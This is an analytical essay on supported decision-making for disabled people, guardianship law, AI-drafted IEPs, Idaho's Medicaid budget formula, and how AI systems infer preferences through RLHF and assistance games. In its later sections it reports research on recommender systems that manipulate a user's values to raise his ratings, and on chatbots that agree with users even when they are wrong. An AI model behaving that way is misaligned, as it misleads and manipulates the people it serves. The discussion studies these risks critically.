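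Some of the silence also comes from how adults treated the person earlier. People form values partly by making choices and living with the results, so a boy who never chose anything more important than a snack gives a proxy little to interpret. If Daniel's IEP team lets him practice refusing things and choosing among activities and among people when he is nine, his mother will know more about him when he is 18.

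### Should guardianship be abolished?

The UN committee wants countries to abolish guardianship. It distinguishes mental capacity, meaning a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the right to hold rights and act on them. The committee argues that this skill varies among all people, but only disabled people lose legal rights for lacking it. It also doubts that anyone can accurately test how another person's mind works. It concludes that a country still violates Article 12 if it introduces supported decision-making but keeps guardianship.

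The committee has not softened its position. In 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025). American courts do not have to follow the committee, because the United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

Largent (2020) describes supported and surrogate decision-making as complementary. A person might rely on supporters in the early years of dementia and on a surrogate later, or move in the other direction while recovering from a brain injury. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent base this on a duty to respect persons, which includes both enhancing self-determination and protecting people who are vulnerable. Placing everyone with a cognitive disability under guardianship would neglect their self-determination, but abolishing guardianship would fail to protect people such as patients in a vegetative state, who cannot make a decision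 however much is explained to them.

Other advocates of supported decision-making also oppose giving everyone full authority regardless of how severe their impairment is. They think support works best for people who can discuss what matters to them, and may not suit someone with whom meaningful dialogue is impossible.

For the patient in a vegetative state, the committee's answer is to act on the best interpretation of her will. But someone has to interpret her will and sign the forms, so the committee's supporter and a conscientious guardian would do much the same work. The two positions differ more over people like Jenny Hatch, who can decide many things with help. Under the committee's rule, a court could never take her rights away. A system that keeps guardianship as a last resort depends on judges to treat it as one, and Michigan's experience suggests that they often don't.

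Complementarity is still the better position, because if the law treated every decision as Daniel's own, it would be harder to hold anyone who actually decided for him to account. The committee's criticism is a good reason to make guardianship narrow, temporary and hard to obtain.

### When help becomes pressure

A supporter has no legal power to decide but may have great influence. The committee recognizes undue influence by signs of "fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation" between the supporter and the person being supported. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, calls this definition narrow because it mostly covers wrongdoing by supporters.

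A loving supporter can take over a decision without doing any of those things. Daniel's mother might always describe her preferred option first or look hurt when he taps the other one. An AI assistant could also influence his choice just by the order in which it lists the options.

Yet a supporter who avoids all influence is not much help. Craigie points out that if a friend asked for advice about a loan, most people would expect the adviser to ask questions and perhaps argue, not just provide a clear leaflet and promise to carry out whatever the friend said. She compares six ways of defining undue influence and considers three potentially suitable for support relationships. One depends on whether the supporter overbore the person's will. Under another, undue influence is inferred from the circumstances, such as a decision that benefits the supporter in a way the relationship does not normally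 justify. The second test would be easier to apply to Daniel, because a court could see that he had signed over his savings to his supporter and would not have to reconstruct what he was thinking.

Peterson and colleagues imagine Jane, a woman with moderate dementia whose doctor offers her a new drug. She talks it over with her husband and daughter for a week. When the doctor asks for her decision, she glances nervously at her husband, who nods and mouths, "It's OK." She replies that she and her family have decided together to decline. The example is meant to show how a decision can be spread across several people. But the doctor cannot tell from the nod whether Jane's husband was reassuring her or telling her what to say.

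The risk is greatest when the supporter also interprets what the person is communicating. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says people should get support even if very few others understand how they communicate. This protects someone like Daniel from losing his rights because strangers cannot understand him, but it would also have protected the facilitators who sincerely believed that their own words came from the person whose hand they held. The committee wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter. For a nonspeaking person, that challenge should include a test of whether the message comes from the person or the supporter.

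Relying on friends and relatives keeps the cost of support low. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* answers the objection that support costs too much by citing projects in Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Australia that drew on people already close to the patient. Those people are also the most likely to inherit the patient's house or to be exhausted by caring for her. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has told a working group to study how to protect people from their supporters' financial and ethical conflicts of interest.

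### Does supported decision-making work?

The laws have spread quickly. Harrison and Trombetta counted 39 states and Washington, D.C., that recognized supported decision-making to some degree in March 2026. In April, Kansas passed a law that lets disabled adults make formal agreements with supporters, according to Open Minds' *Kansas Establishes Supported Decision-Making Agreements For Adults With Disabilities* (2026). The latest count, in *State Supported Decision-Making Laws and Court Decisions*, is at least 40 states and Washington, D.C. Some of these states have detailed rules for agreements, while others only mention supported decision-making in their laws.

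The evidence is much thinner. In *I Want to Be Interdependent* (2026), Hyseni, Martinis and colleagues coached adults with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder to make a plan and choose a supporter, usually a partner or close relative. The article lists 31 participants in one place and 34 in another, and 22 completed all four interviews. Jonathan Martinis was Jenny Hatch's lawyer.

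Most participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the way they used support, but the share fell from 91 percent at the third interview to 75 percent at the fourth. The pandemic may have contributed to the fall. These figures are hard to interpret because the supporter was in the room for the interviews, and a participant might not want to criticize her husband in front of him. There was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether people made decisions that suited them better than before.

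The study is more useful for what participants said they wanted. In an emergency, 95 percent said they would want a psychiatrist or other doctor to decide, with their supporter there to ask questions and keep them calm. People can value authority over their lives and still choose to hand over part of it in a crisis. Several participants also had little to decide, however good their support was. One woman said of her new apartment, "they just moved me; I had no choice."

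An earlier study by Karlawish and colleagues (2008) looked at people with Alzheimer's disease in a drug trial. With a friend or relative involved, those who could not legally consent took part in decisions about the research as much as those who could. This is encouraging, but people can take part without influencing the result, as parents at IEP meetings know. Peterson and colleagues concede that there is not enough evidence to claim that formal agreements benefit the person.

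The evidence for guardianship is no stronger, since states do not keep reliable counts of who has a guardian. Without good evidence that either works better, the reason to try support first is that it is much easier to undo. If Daniel's supporters serve him badly at 18, he or someone who knows him can replace them within a week. Removing a guardian would take a lawsuit, and he would need help to bring it.

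## What happens when software drafts or sets the plan?

Daniel's teacher may no longer write the first draft of his goals herself. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, 57 percent of special education teachers said they had used AI in 2024–25 to help with IEPs or with accommodation plans under Section 504, up from 39 percent the year before. Blad (2025), in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, reports that 15 percent had used AI to write whole plans, up from 8 percent. Only 275 special education teachers took part, so the margin of error on the 57 percent is about six points either way.

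An IEP team can change a draft before it takes effect. Some public agencies go further and use a formula to set how much support a disabled adult gets. A person who gets too little then has to appeal.

### Can a chatbot write a good goal?

In *Chatting With GPT*, Rakap (2024) randomly assigned 22 teachers who were new to special education to write goals for autistic children with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it wrote goals that scored higher for quality, and spent less time on them, according to a summary in Chen and Ou (2026), *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*. This is an early result from a small group. Government Technology describes a similar finding among teachers of autistic preschoolers, 15 of whom used ChatGPT.

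Experienced teachers may have less to gain from drafting goals with AI. Waterfield and colleagues (2025) gave experienced special education teachers a written profile of a student and asked them to write goals from it, first on their own and then with ChatGPT. The two sets showed no statistically significant difference on six qualities, including clarity and measurability, according to Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs*. This doesn't prove the goals were equally good, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference. Most of the teachers thought the ChatGPT goals were as good as a teacher's or better.

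Raters in a study like this can check whether a goal is measurable and fits the profile, but not whether it suits a real child, because they see only the profile. Suppose Daniel's teacher types that he is nine, autistic and nonspeaking, makes two requests a day and drops to the floor when he wants something. A chatbot could easily return the goal of eight requests a day, and a rater would probably score it highly. If the teacher left out his grandmother's picture, the rater couldn't tell from the goal. The ratings also don't measure whether students learned more.

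### Goals from a conversation with a parent

Chen and Ou's system starts from the transcript of an interview between a parent and a teacher in Taiwan, instead of a teacher's summary. It picks out the parent's concerns, marks one as the main concern, and produces an annual goal with two or three smaller goals for the school terms. Each concern has to fit one of six areas of development, such as communication or self-care, and each goal must include a count, a number of minutes, or a percentage.

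GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the interviews, and no real parent took part. Its instructions described the kind of parent speaking, such as an anxious one who goes along with the teacher or a defensive one who denies the problem. Two special education teachers thought nearly all the transcripts sounded realistic. Chen and Ou trained a small language model on 582 examples and tested it on ten more invented interviews.

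The small model's output scored 0.779 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to teachers' answers. The best of four larger commercial and open models, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.726. But GPT-5.5 had drafted those answers, and two teachers corrected them. They left 64 percent of the draft's fields unchanged and took less than three minutes per case on average, compared with an estimated 30 minutes to write the answers from scratch.

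The two teachers agreed on the area of the main concern in all 25 interviews they worked on. They may have agreed because the answers were obvious or because both followed the draft in front of them. If the draft overlooked something and neither teacher noticed, a system that also overlooked it would score better than one that caught it.

Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a goal is ambitious enough. "Three requests a day" and "eight requests a day" are almost the same phrase, but they would set very different expectations for Daniel's progress over the year. Chen and Ou say they did not measure the educational quality of the goals and leave that to future work.

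The system's most useful feature may be that it quotes the parent. Daniel's mother could read the concern at the top of the page and see whether it was hers. She would still need to check the quotations, since 21 of 24 matched the transcript exactly in the best version. Daniel would have no part in the process, because the interviews are only between adults.

### Time, privacy and sameness

Teachers use these tools mainly because they are short of time. Mary Acebu, a middle school teacher in California, used to need about 45 minutes to write three or four goals for a student, partly because she had to search a thick binder of state standards. She now uses chatbots she set up with those standards and checks what they produce. She told NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) that she used to arrive at 6:30 for students who came at 8, and now arrives half an hour before them. Casey Celeste,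 another special education teacher, told Edutopia that a solid IEP used to take her four to six hours and that AI has cut this by more than half.

Whole districts report similar savings. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes one such district and includes experts' warnings that teachers need training and that districts must protect students' privacy. These reports establish that drafting is faster, but not how the saved time is used. Acebu says she spends it with students, and one of them has learned to read since he joined her class. A district could also use the time to give each teacher more students. Ariana Aboulafia, who wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's report on AI and IEPs, calls the tools "a Band-Aid" for overwork.

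Aboulafia also objects that AI models work by recognizing patterns, which she considers partly incompatible with a law that requires an individual plan. A model trained on thousands of goals for nonspeaking nine-year-olds will tend to produce a typical one for Daniel. But schools produced typical goals long before chatbots. Blad reports that the software many teachers already used has drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman, who worked with Waterfield on the ChatGPT study, is reviewing 1,100 anonymous IEPs written before consumer AI was available, and can often tell which ones came from the same teacher because the wording and goals repeat.

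A chatbot could do better than a menu, because a teacher can tell it what is particular about a child, but privacy limits what the teacher can share. Federal law protects student records, and a teacher who pastes test results into an unsecured chatbot may break it. K-12 Dive notes that the risk depends partly on which version of a chatbot the teacher uses and whether the district has an agreement with the company. Acebu advises leaving out anything that could identify the student. For Daniel, that might include his grandmother's move and the way he uses her picture, which are the details that would make a goal specific to him.

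Chen and Ou propose running the model on a single consumer graphics card at the school, so the interview never has to leave the building. This is better than asking teachers to describe children vaguely, although a small local model may be less capable. Districts can also buy tools from companies that promise to protect the data, but a breach could still expose it.

In the 2025 survey of 806 teachers across many subjects, only 22 percent said they had received training or guidance on the risks of AI. Georgia tells its educators not to use AI for high-stakes purposes such as IEPs. A ban may be hard to enforce when teachers can use free chatbots at home, and a teacher who breaks it has a reason to hide that from the student's parents.

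Parents are less worried than the objections might suggest. In the survey, 64 percent of the 336 parents whose child had an IEP or a Section 504 plan thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI to develop or inform the plan. The question covered a wide range of uses, so a parent could answer yes because they approved of teachers using AI to summarize test data, and still object to an AI-written plan that nobody had edited.

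### Parents bring their own chatbots

At an IEP meeting, a parent usually knows less about the law and has fewer documents than the school, and AI can narrow that gap. Connecticut's notice of parents' rights is 41 pages long. David Bateman, the former hearing officer who summarized the national dispute figures, told CT Mirror that parents are using ChatGPT to summarize such notices. He says the summaries are "not bad" and that some of these parents had never looked at the notice before.

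Stone reports in *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?* that parents also use AI to put a plan into plain language, prepare questions and propose goals. Kimberly Morris, a former preschool teacher, saw parents use it to create goals for home that matched the ones at school. Daniel's mother could use a chatbot to turn "he misses his grandmother" into a measurable goal about talking to people who are far away. The team would find that goal harder to dismiss than a passing remark, although a district that had already decided could still ignore it.

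Some of what parents bring is too long to be useful. Phyllis Wolfram, who directs an association of special education administrators, told Stone that a request of 20 or 30 pages can take a teacher most of a day to read. A teacher who saves hours by using a chatbot may therefore spend them reading requests that parents wrote with one.

CADRE, the federally funded center that collects the dispute figures, published *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy In Special Education* (2026). The guide recommends using AI to learn terms, organize concerns and practice explaining them, but tells parents to keep the child's name, evaluations and IEP out of the chatbot. Many parents enter this information anyway because they want the plan explained.

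The guide also warns that AI tends to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, which is a form of acquiescence. If Daniel's mother asks whether the district is cheating him of therapy, a chatbot may tell her that it is. Asking it for the district's best argument would be a useful check.

CADRE advises parents not to let AI decide whether they should file a complaint, and to consider a phone call or a meeting first. This advice is sensible when the problem is a misunderstanding, but a call or meeting would have done little for a family like the Deals.

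### Is AI causing more complaints?

The evidence that AI has contributed to the rise in special education complaints is anecdotal, as Arundel (2026) notes in *What is AI’s role in the special education dispute resolution process?* CADRE's director, Melanie Reese, told CT Mirror that her center was hearing of more complaints written with AI, some citing the wrong laws. Connecticut's special education director said filings had become longer and cited more statutes.

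School administrators told Education Week about complaints in unusually academic language and replies that came too fast for anyone to have written them unaided. A few had used AI-detection tools, which can be wrong, and one said a parent had admitted using ChatGPT. Even if the administrators were right about who used AI, those parents might have filed shorter complaints without it. States could learn more by asking people who file complaints whether they used AI and whether they would have filed without it.

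A complaint written with AI can still be justified. Michele McKinley, who runs special education in Bridgeport, Connecticut, wishes parents would talk to the district first, but understands that some feel intimidated and have no lawyer or advocate. The main danger for these parents is that the AI will make a mistake and state it confidently. CADRE warns that AI often produces filings that are unclear or lack required information, which can lead to delay or dismissal.

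Lawyers make these mistakes too. In *Wilkes v. Canyons School District*, a Utah case, parents wanted to raise claims from before the usual two-year limit. Their argument relied on court decisions invented by AI, and the judge sided with the district on the time limit. In May 2026 she ordered the parents' attorney to pay the district $7,000, according to Zirkel in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026). The child had lost his special education in sixth grade and then got worse, so the family's complaint may have had merit.

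### Idaho's budget formula

The disputes so far were over words that someone could still rewrite, but adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho faced a budget figure. The state's Medicaid program pays for help that lets them live in the community instead of an institution, such as staff who assist them at home. Each year an assessor recorded a person's needs and everyday skills. The state entered the answers into a "budget tool," a statistical formula that predicted what the person's support should cost, and the result became the person's budget for the year.

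Around 2011, many people's budgets fell sharply, though their needs had not changed. When they asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on their behalf in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a court made the state hand over the formula, which was a spreadsheet.

The state had built the formula from its records of past participants. Richard Eppink, the ACLU lawyer who led the case, later said that before building the formula, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of those records because they contained entry errors or made no sense. Discarding bad records is normal, but when so many are discarded, the rest may no longer resemble the people whose budgets the formula will set. The errors also cast doubt on the records the state kept, since the same staff and procedures had produced them.

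Even with better data, the formula would have had another weakness. A formula of this kind is based on what the state used to spend on people with similar answers. If the state had given too little help to people who could not ask for more, the formula would underestimate what they needed.

The notices failed for the simpler reason that they told people their new budget without properly explaining why it had gone down. A man whose budget fell could not tell whether the assessor had written down a wrong answer, the state had changed the formula, or someone thought he had become more independent, and each would call for a different objection. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Idaho from cutting budgets without adequate notice.

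In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula itself was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. He required the state to fix the tool and test it regularly, give people better explanations, and make sure that those who could not handle an appeal alone had a suitable person to help them. The case covered about 4,000 people. In a settlement that the court approved the following year, Idaho agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets.

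Without the order about a helper, the right to appeal would have been nearly useless to many of these people. The state was asking adults with intellectual disabilities to find the flaw in a regression model, which even their lawyers needed experts to do.

### Australia's standard assessment

Other formulas may still be worth using despite Idaho's failure. When officials decide each budget by judgment, two people with the same needs can get very different amounts, and families who can pay for expert reports have an advantage. American special education has this problem too. A standard assessment could treat people more evenly, and an agency can test a formula on thousands of cases, which it cannot do with an official's intuition.

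Australia has used this argument to change its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for more than 700,000 people. The government first proposed "independent assessments," in which a contractor who did not know the person would give standard tests. It dropped the idea in July 2021 after disability groups and state governments objected. Many people feared that a stranger would misjudge them in a few hours and that the government's real aim was to cut costs.

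A 2024 law brought back a standard assessment in a different form. In September 2025 the agency that runs the scheme said it would use the I-CAN, a structured interview in which a trained assessor asks how much support a person needs in different parts of life. People should no longer have to collect and pay for as many medical reports. Under the agency's 2025 timetable, people aged 16 and over would start moving to the new plans in mid-2026.

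The assessment measures support needs instead of ranking diagnoses, which is a strength. But much depends on how the agency converts the answers into money. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that a computer program would generate the budget and that staff would have little room to change it. The review tribunal could send a person back for another assessment but could not set a different budget itself. If so, a woman who convinced the tribunal that her budget was too low might be assessed again and receive much the same amount, because the formula would be the same. England's proposal to stop its tribunal from choosing a child's school has a similar weakness.

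### A draft to reject and a number to appeal

Suppose Daniel is 25 and a formula cuts his support from 30 hours a week to 20. To stop the cut, he or someone else has to understand the notice, find out which answer lowered his hours, meet a deadline and persuade an official that the formula is wrong about him. When he was nine and software drafted one of his goals, his mother could tell the teacher in person that it left out his grandmother. She did not need to know how the software worked, and the teacher could change the goal while they talked.

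A poor goal that a chatbot drafts for Daniel affects only him, at least until other teachers accept the same goal for their students, but an error in a budget formula affects everyone the formula covers on the same day, including people who will never realize that they could object. An agency can reduce this danger by treating the formula's result as a proposal, letting an official who knows the person raise the amount, and keeping the old budget in place during an appeal, as the stay-put rule does for students.

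But a draft offers this protection only if somebody reads it critically. A teacher with 30 plans to finish may approve whatever the chatbot returns, and some of the 15 percent who have used AI to write whole plans may do this. Parents can still object at the meeting, but they will probably assume that a person who knows their child chose the goals.

According to Blad, Coleman and Waterfield recommend that teachers tell the family and the rest of the team when they have used AI, show which parts it generated and keep a record of their edits. The record of edits would be the most useful, because a supervisor could see in a few minutes if a teacher had changed nothing in 30 drafts for 30 different children.

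## What do AI systems assume when they learn what a person wants?

Daniel's teacher has to describe him before a chatbot can draft his goal. Other AI systems infer what a user wants from the user's own choices, which might suit Daniel better because he cannot speak. These inferences depend on assumptions about how wants lead to choices, and Daniel may not choose in the way the designers assume.

### How choices become numbers

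Suppose an app on Daniel's tablet shows him two pictures at a time, bubbles and a drum, and records which one he taps. The developers assume that each option has some value to him and that he picks the better one more often, though not every time. If rA is the value of the bubbles and rB the value of the drum, the chance that he picks the bubbles is:

P(A over B) = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB)

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. When the two values are equal, he picks each option half the time. Only the gap between them matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the chance unchanged. The app can therefore work backward from his choices to the gap:

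rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. If Daniel picks the bubbles 90 percent of the time, the odds are nine to one and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Chatbot developers use the same formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model because raters could never read every answer.

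People may reward different qualities in AI responses from the ones they say they care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the priorities that 1,396 people stated in a survey with their ratings of 29,347 AI responses. Length, formatting and the language of refusals were not covered in the survey, but they tracked the ratings at least as closely as rough measures of the qualities that were. It is not obvious whether the survey or the ratings better reflect what these people wanted.

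### When Daniel taps whatever is on the right

Suppose Daniel picks the bubbles 90 percent of the time when he is paying attention. But on half the trials, he is tired or distracted and taps whatever is on the right. The app's developers do not know this, so they apply the formula to all his taps.

| Daniel's attention and the position of the bubbles | How often he picks the bubbles | Inferred gap |
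|---|---|---|
| Always attends | 90% | 2.20 |
| Attends half the time, bubbles equally often on each side | 70% | 0.85 |
| Attends half the time, bubbles always on the left | 45% | −0.20 |
| Attends half the time, bubbles always on the right | 95% | 2.94 |

When the bubbles appear equally often on the left and right, he picks them in 45 percent of all trials because he wants them and in another 25 percent because they happen to be on the right. The app underestimates how much he prefers them but still correctly ranks them first. If the bubbles are always on the left, he never taps them by accident, and the app ranks the drum first. A thousand more trials with the same layout would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

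A therapist who swaps the sides during a preference test can correct the error. Daniel picks the bubbles 95 percent of the time when they are on the right and 45 percent when they are on the left. The 50-point difference is the share of trials on which he ignores the pictures. In the other half, he picks the bubbles 45 times out of 50, so the true figure is 90 percent.

If the bubbles have always been on the left, the developers cannot do this calculation, because a boy who always pays attention and slightly prefers the drum would produce the same 45 percent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018). Researchers who see only people's choices cannot separate what those people want from the mistakes they make, even if the researchers favor the simplest explanation. In principle, the same behavior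 could come from someone who tries to get what they like least. Researchers need outside knowledge, such as a teacher's remark that Daniel taps on the right when he is tired.

### Assistance games

Training a chatbot on ratings gives it little incentive to learn what a particular user wants, because each answer is scored separately. An assistance game provides that incentive. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a goal that only the person knows at first. The machine starts with a range of possible goals and updates the probability of each as it observes the person's actions. Its success depends on the real goal, not on the person's approval, so it gains nothing by flattering or deceiving the person.

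Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An AI assistant helped a player build a house without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs the player had in mind. When a player outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height. Human players needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

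This works only if the machine has an accurate model of how people behave when they want something. Suppose Daniel leads a home robot to the window, and the robot considers it equally likely that he wants the window open or wants to look outside. He would walk to the window in either case, so the robot learns nothing from the walk. Suppose he then reaches for the latch, which he would do 80 percent of the time when he wants the window open and 20 percent of the time when he doesn't. The probability that he wants it open rises from 50 to 80 percent. But the robot has to get those percentages from somewhere, and the behavior of other nine-year-olds may be a poor guide to Daniel's.

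Some people make the inference easier by acting to show what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that in one class of assistance games, there is a limit to what a standard method of inferring goals from behavior can learn. The limit disappears when the person picks actions that distinguish one goal from another and the machine interprets them accordingly. For example, someone who wants the window open might go straight to the latch to show the robot. To do this, Daniel would have to understand what the robot could misunderstand, which is a lot to ask of a child still learning to make requests.

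Assistance games also assume that the person knows the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) calls the human "informed" and the assistant "uninformed." Those labels fit a Minecraft player with a picture of a house reasonably well, but they fit the man with dementia who refuses his heart medicine less well, because he may have no settled goal.

### Whose wants do the data describe?

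All these methods assume that people understand what they are choosing between, which isn't true in his case. The formula would assign the medicine a large negative value after a year of refusals, even though he has never weighed taking the pill against having a heart attack.

Developers also assume that the choices come from the user. In *Co-STAR* (2026), people with dementia tried a therapy robot at home for a week. Several asked for changes themselves. Esther, who was sensitive to loud noises, wanted the volume at a middle setting. But Priscilla's daughter was the one who asked for a volume control. If a robot stored every adjustment as the patient's own preference, the daughter would become a proxy without anyone noticing. The same would happen if an aide tapped Daniel's tablet for him to save time.

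A system trained on other people's ratings works well for a user who resembles those people. Suppose nine out of ten raters always prefer a detailed answer, and the tenth, who has an intellectual disability, always prefers a short one in plain words. The detailed answer wins 90 percent of comparisons, so the formula gives a gap of 2.2, just as it did for Daniel and the bubbles. The formula treats a firm disagreement between people as slight inconsistency in one person. The tenth rater would then get detailed answers every time.

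Collecting more comparisons between two answers may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such comparisons cannot reveal how tastes vary among raters, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training on people's preferences can act as a hidden rule for combining the wishes of people who disagree. The choice of participants matters too. Those in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), a study of how robots learn preferences, were 42 university students aged 18 to 32.

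### When the system changes what the person wants

The formula also treats a person's values as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when those values change, and when the AI system can help change them.

In one example, a user named Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender system shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. He rates the first at −100 and each later one at +100, so after three his ratings total +100. A system trained to maximize his total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, would therefore convert him. It could succeed by that measure without ever serving his original wishes.

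Developers could instead have the system judge everything by Bob's original wishes. That would protect him if he started as a skeptic, but if he started as a believer, the system would pull him back whenever he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in." Asking him again every month might not help, since by then he would ask to stay as he was. Judging by his final wishes is worse, because the system could change his wishes to whatever is easiest to satisfy.

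Daniel's tablet could do something similar on a smaller scale. If its developers trained it to predict his next tap, it could make his taps easier to predict by putting crackers at the front of every screen until his interests narrowed and he rarely looked for anything else.

Yet schools exist partly to change what children want. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant, and that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. For instance, a boy might hate his first reading lesson and love every one after he learns to read. His ratings could match Bob's, so a developer cannot tell from the ratings which system is teaching and which is manipulating.

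Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose wants change. All of them either permit harmful influence or are too cautious. The most cautious lets a system act only if the person's present self and every possible future self would rate its behavior at least as highly as doing nothing. Under that rule, a boy who hates reading lessons could veto them even if he would be glad of them as an adult.

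These examples are invented, and they assume that the designers know exactly what each version of the person would want. They show that the problem can arise, but not how often it does. The argument is still convincing, because better data would not solve the problem. Someone would still have to decide which changes to a person's preferences are legitimate. An IEP team makes that decision openly when it writes that Daniel should learn to ask for help, and his mother can object before the teaching starts. A tablet could change what he likes without anyone deciding that it should. Tan and colleagues would have AI systems follow negotiated norms instead of trying to satisfy preferences.

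### Correcting for biased choices

Researchers have tried to build people's mistakes into the choice model, usually by multiplying the gap in value by a number, β (beta), that represents how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very large β they almost never choose the worse option. When the sides are balanced, a β of about 0.39 would explain why Daniel's true gap of 2.2 looks like 0.85. When the bubbles are always on the left, only a negative β would fit, meaning he tends to choose what he likes less. A single β can account for random mistakes but not for a habit that always favors the same option.

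*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β, the assumed rationality of a person's choices, from one choice to the next. A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, and choices that are more likely to be biased count less in training. The researchers tested this on questions with known answers, using training data in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. The model chose correctly 67.6 percent of the time when trained with this method, compared with 42.4 percent without this training and 1.8 percent when trained with a fixed β.

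The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for biases that the judge identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, and was at most one point where the judge's accuracy was close to chance. The researchers simulated the biased choices, so the method has not been tested on the mistakes of real raters, including disabled ones. The test questions also had right answers, but there is no such answer to whether Daniel should prefer bubbles. A judge based only on common tastes might dismiss an unusual wish as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but think it is justified for errors that psychologists have documented well. That defense is much stronger for errors in judging probability than for a disabled person's choice of where to live.

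### Asking when unsure

A system that is unsure what someone wants could ask, but earlier chatbots rarely did. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Most could often recognize an ambiguous question when told to look for one, but none asked for clarification more than about 5 percent of the time. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) let 21 models ask simulated users up to five questions before answering. The models asked 1.42 on average, and 29 percent of their attempts to personalize an answer suited the user worse than a generic answer.

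Assistants now ask users questions more often, which creates a different problem. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before it answered. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the stated requirements.

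People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss an error on a topic the assistant had asked about. The part the assistant got right seems to have reassured them. For example, it could install the lock the way they preferred but two weeks late.

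The participants were online workers and native English speakers, and they could have caught the errors by rereading the instructions. Daniel could not check an answer that way. His mother might answer the questions for him, feel that the assistant understood her son, and check its suggestions less closely. Asking more questions could also add to the errors when the person says yes to most of them.

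### Personalization, and who has tested it

Another approach is to fit a model to each user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures progress using pairs of good answers in which only one meets a particular user's needs. The best reward model picked the right answer 75.94 percent of the time in its strongest subject, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the main test left out the user's history, because standard reward models are not trained to use it. The score therefore mostly shows how well a general sense of a good answer predicts which one a particular user needs.

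Many of the users in this research are not real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) relies on three common benchmarks. Two construct users' preferences from different measures of quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) includes 1,287 real people, who averaged six conversations each. Its method starts from what users have in common and adapts to a new user from a few examples, which would help someone who can give only a few. However, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which included a 34-person study, suggests that learning from a population can identify common kinds of preference but cannot fully determine how each user wants them applied.

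In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. They filled in a questionnaire, compared pairs of settings, and said or typed what they thought to give their preferences for the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

The full set of comparisons had 153 pairs. Participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Free comments took about six minutes and the questionnaire about four. A language model turned the comments into rules for the robot, such as keeping farther away when it approaches from the side. Participants generally thought the resulting settings suited them, and occupational therapists judged the settings safe. The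 researchers did not compare these settings with those from the other two methods, so the study shows that free comments are less tiring than comparisons, but not that they produce better settings.

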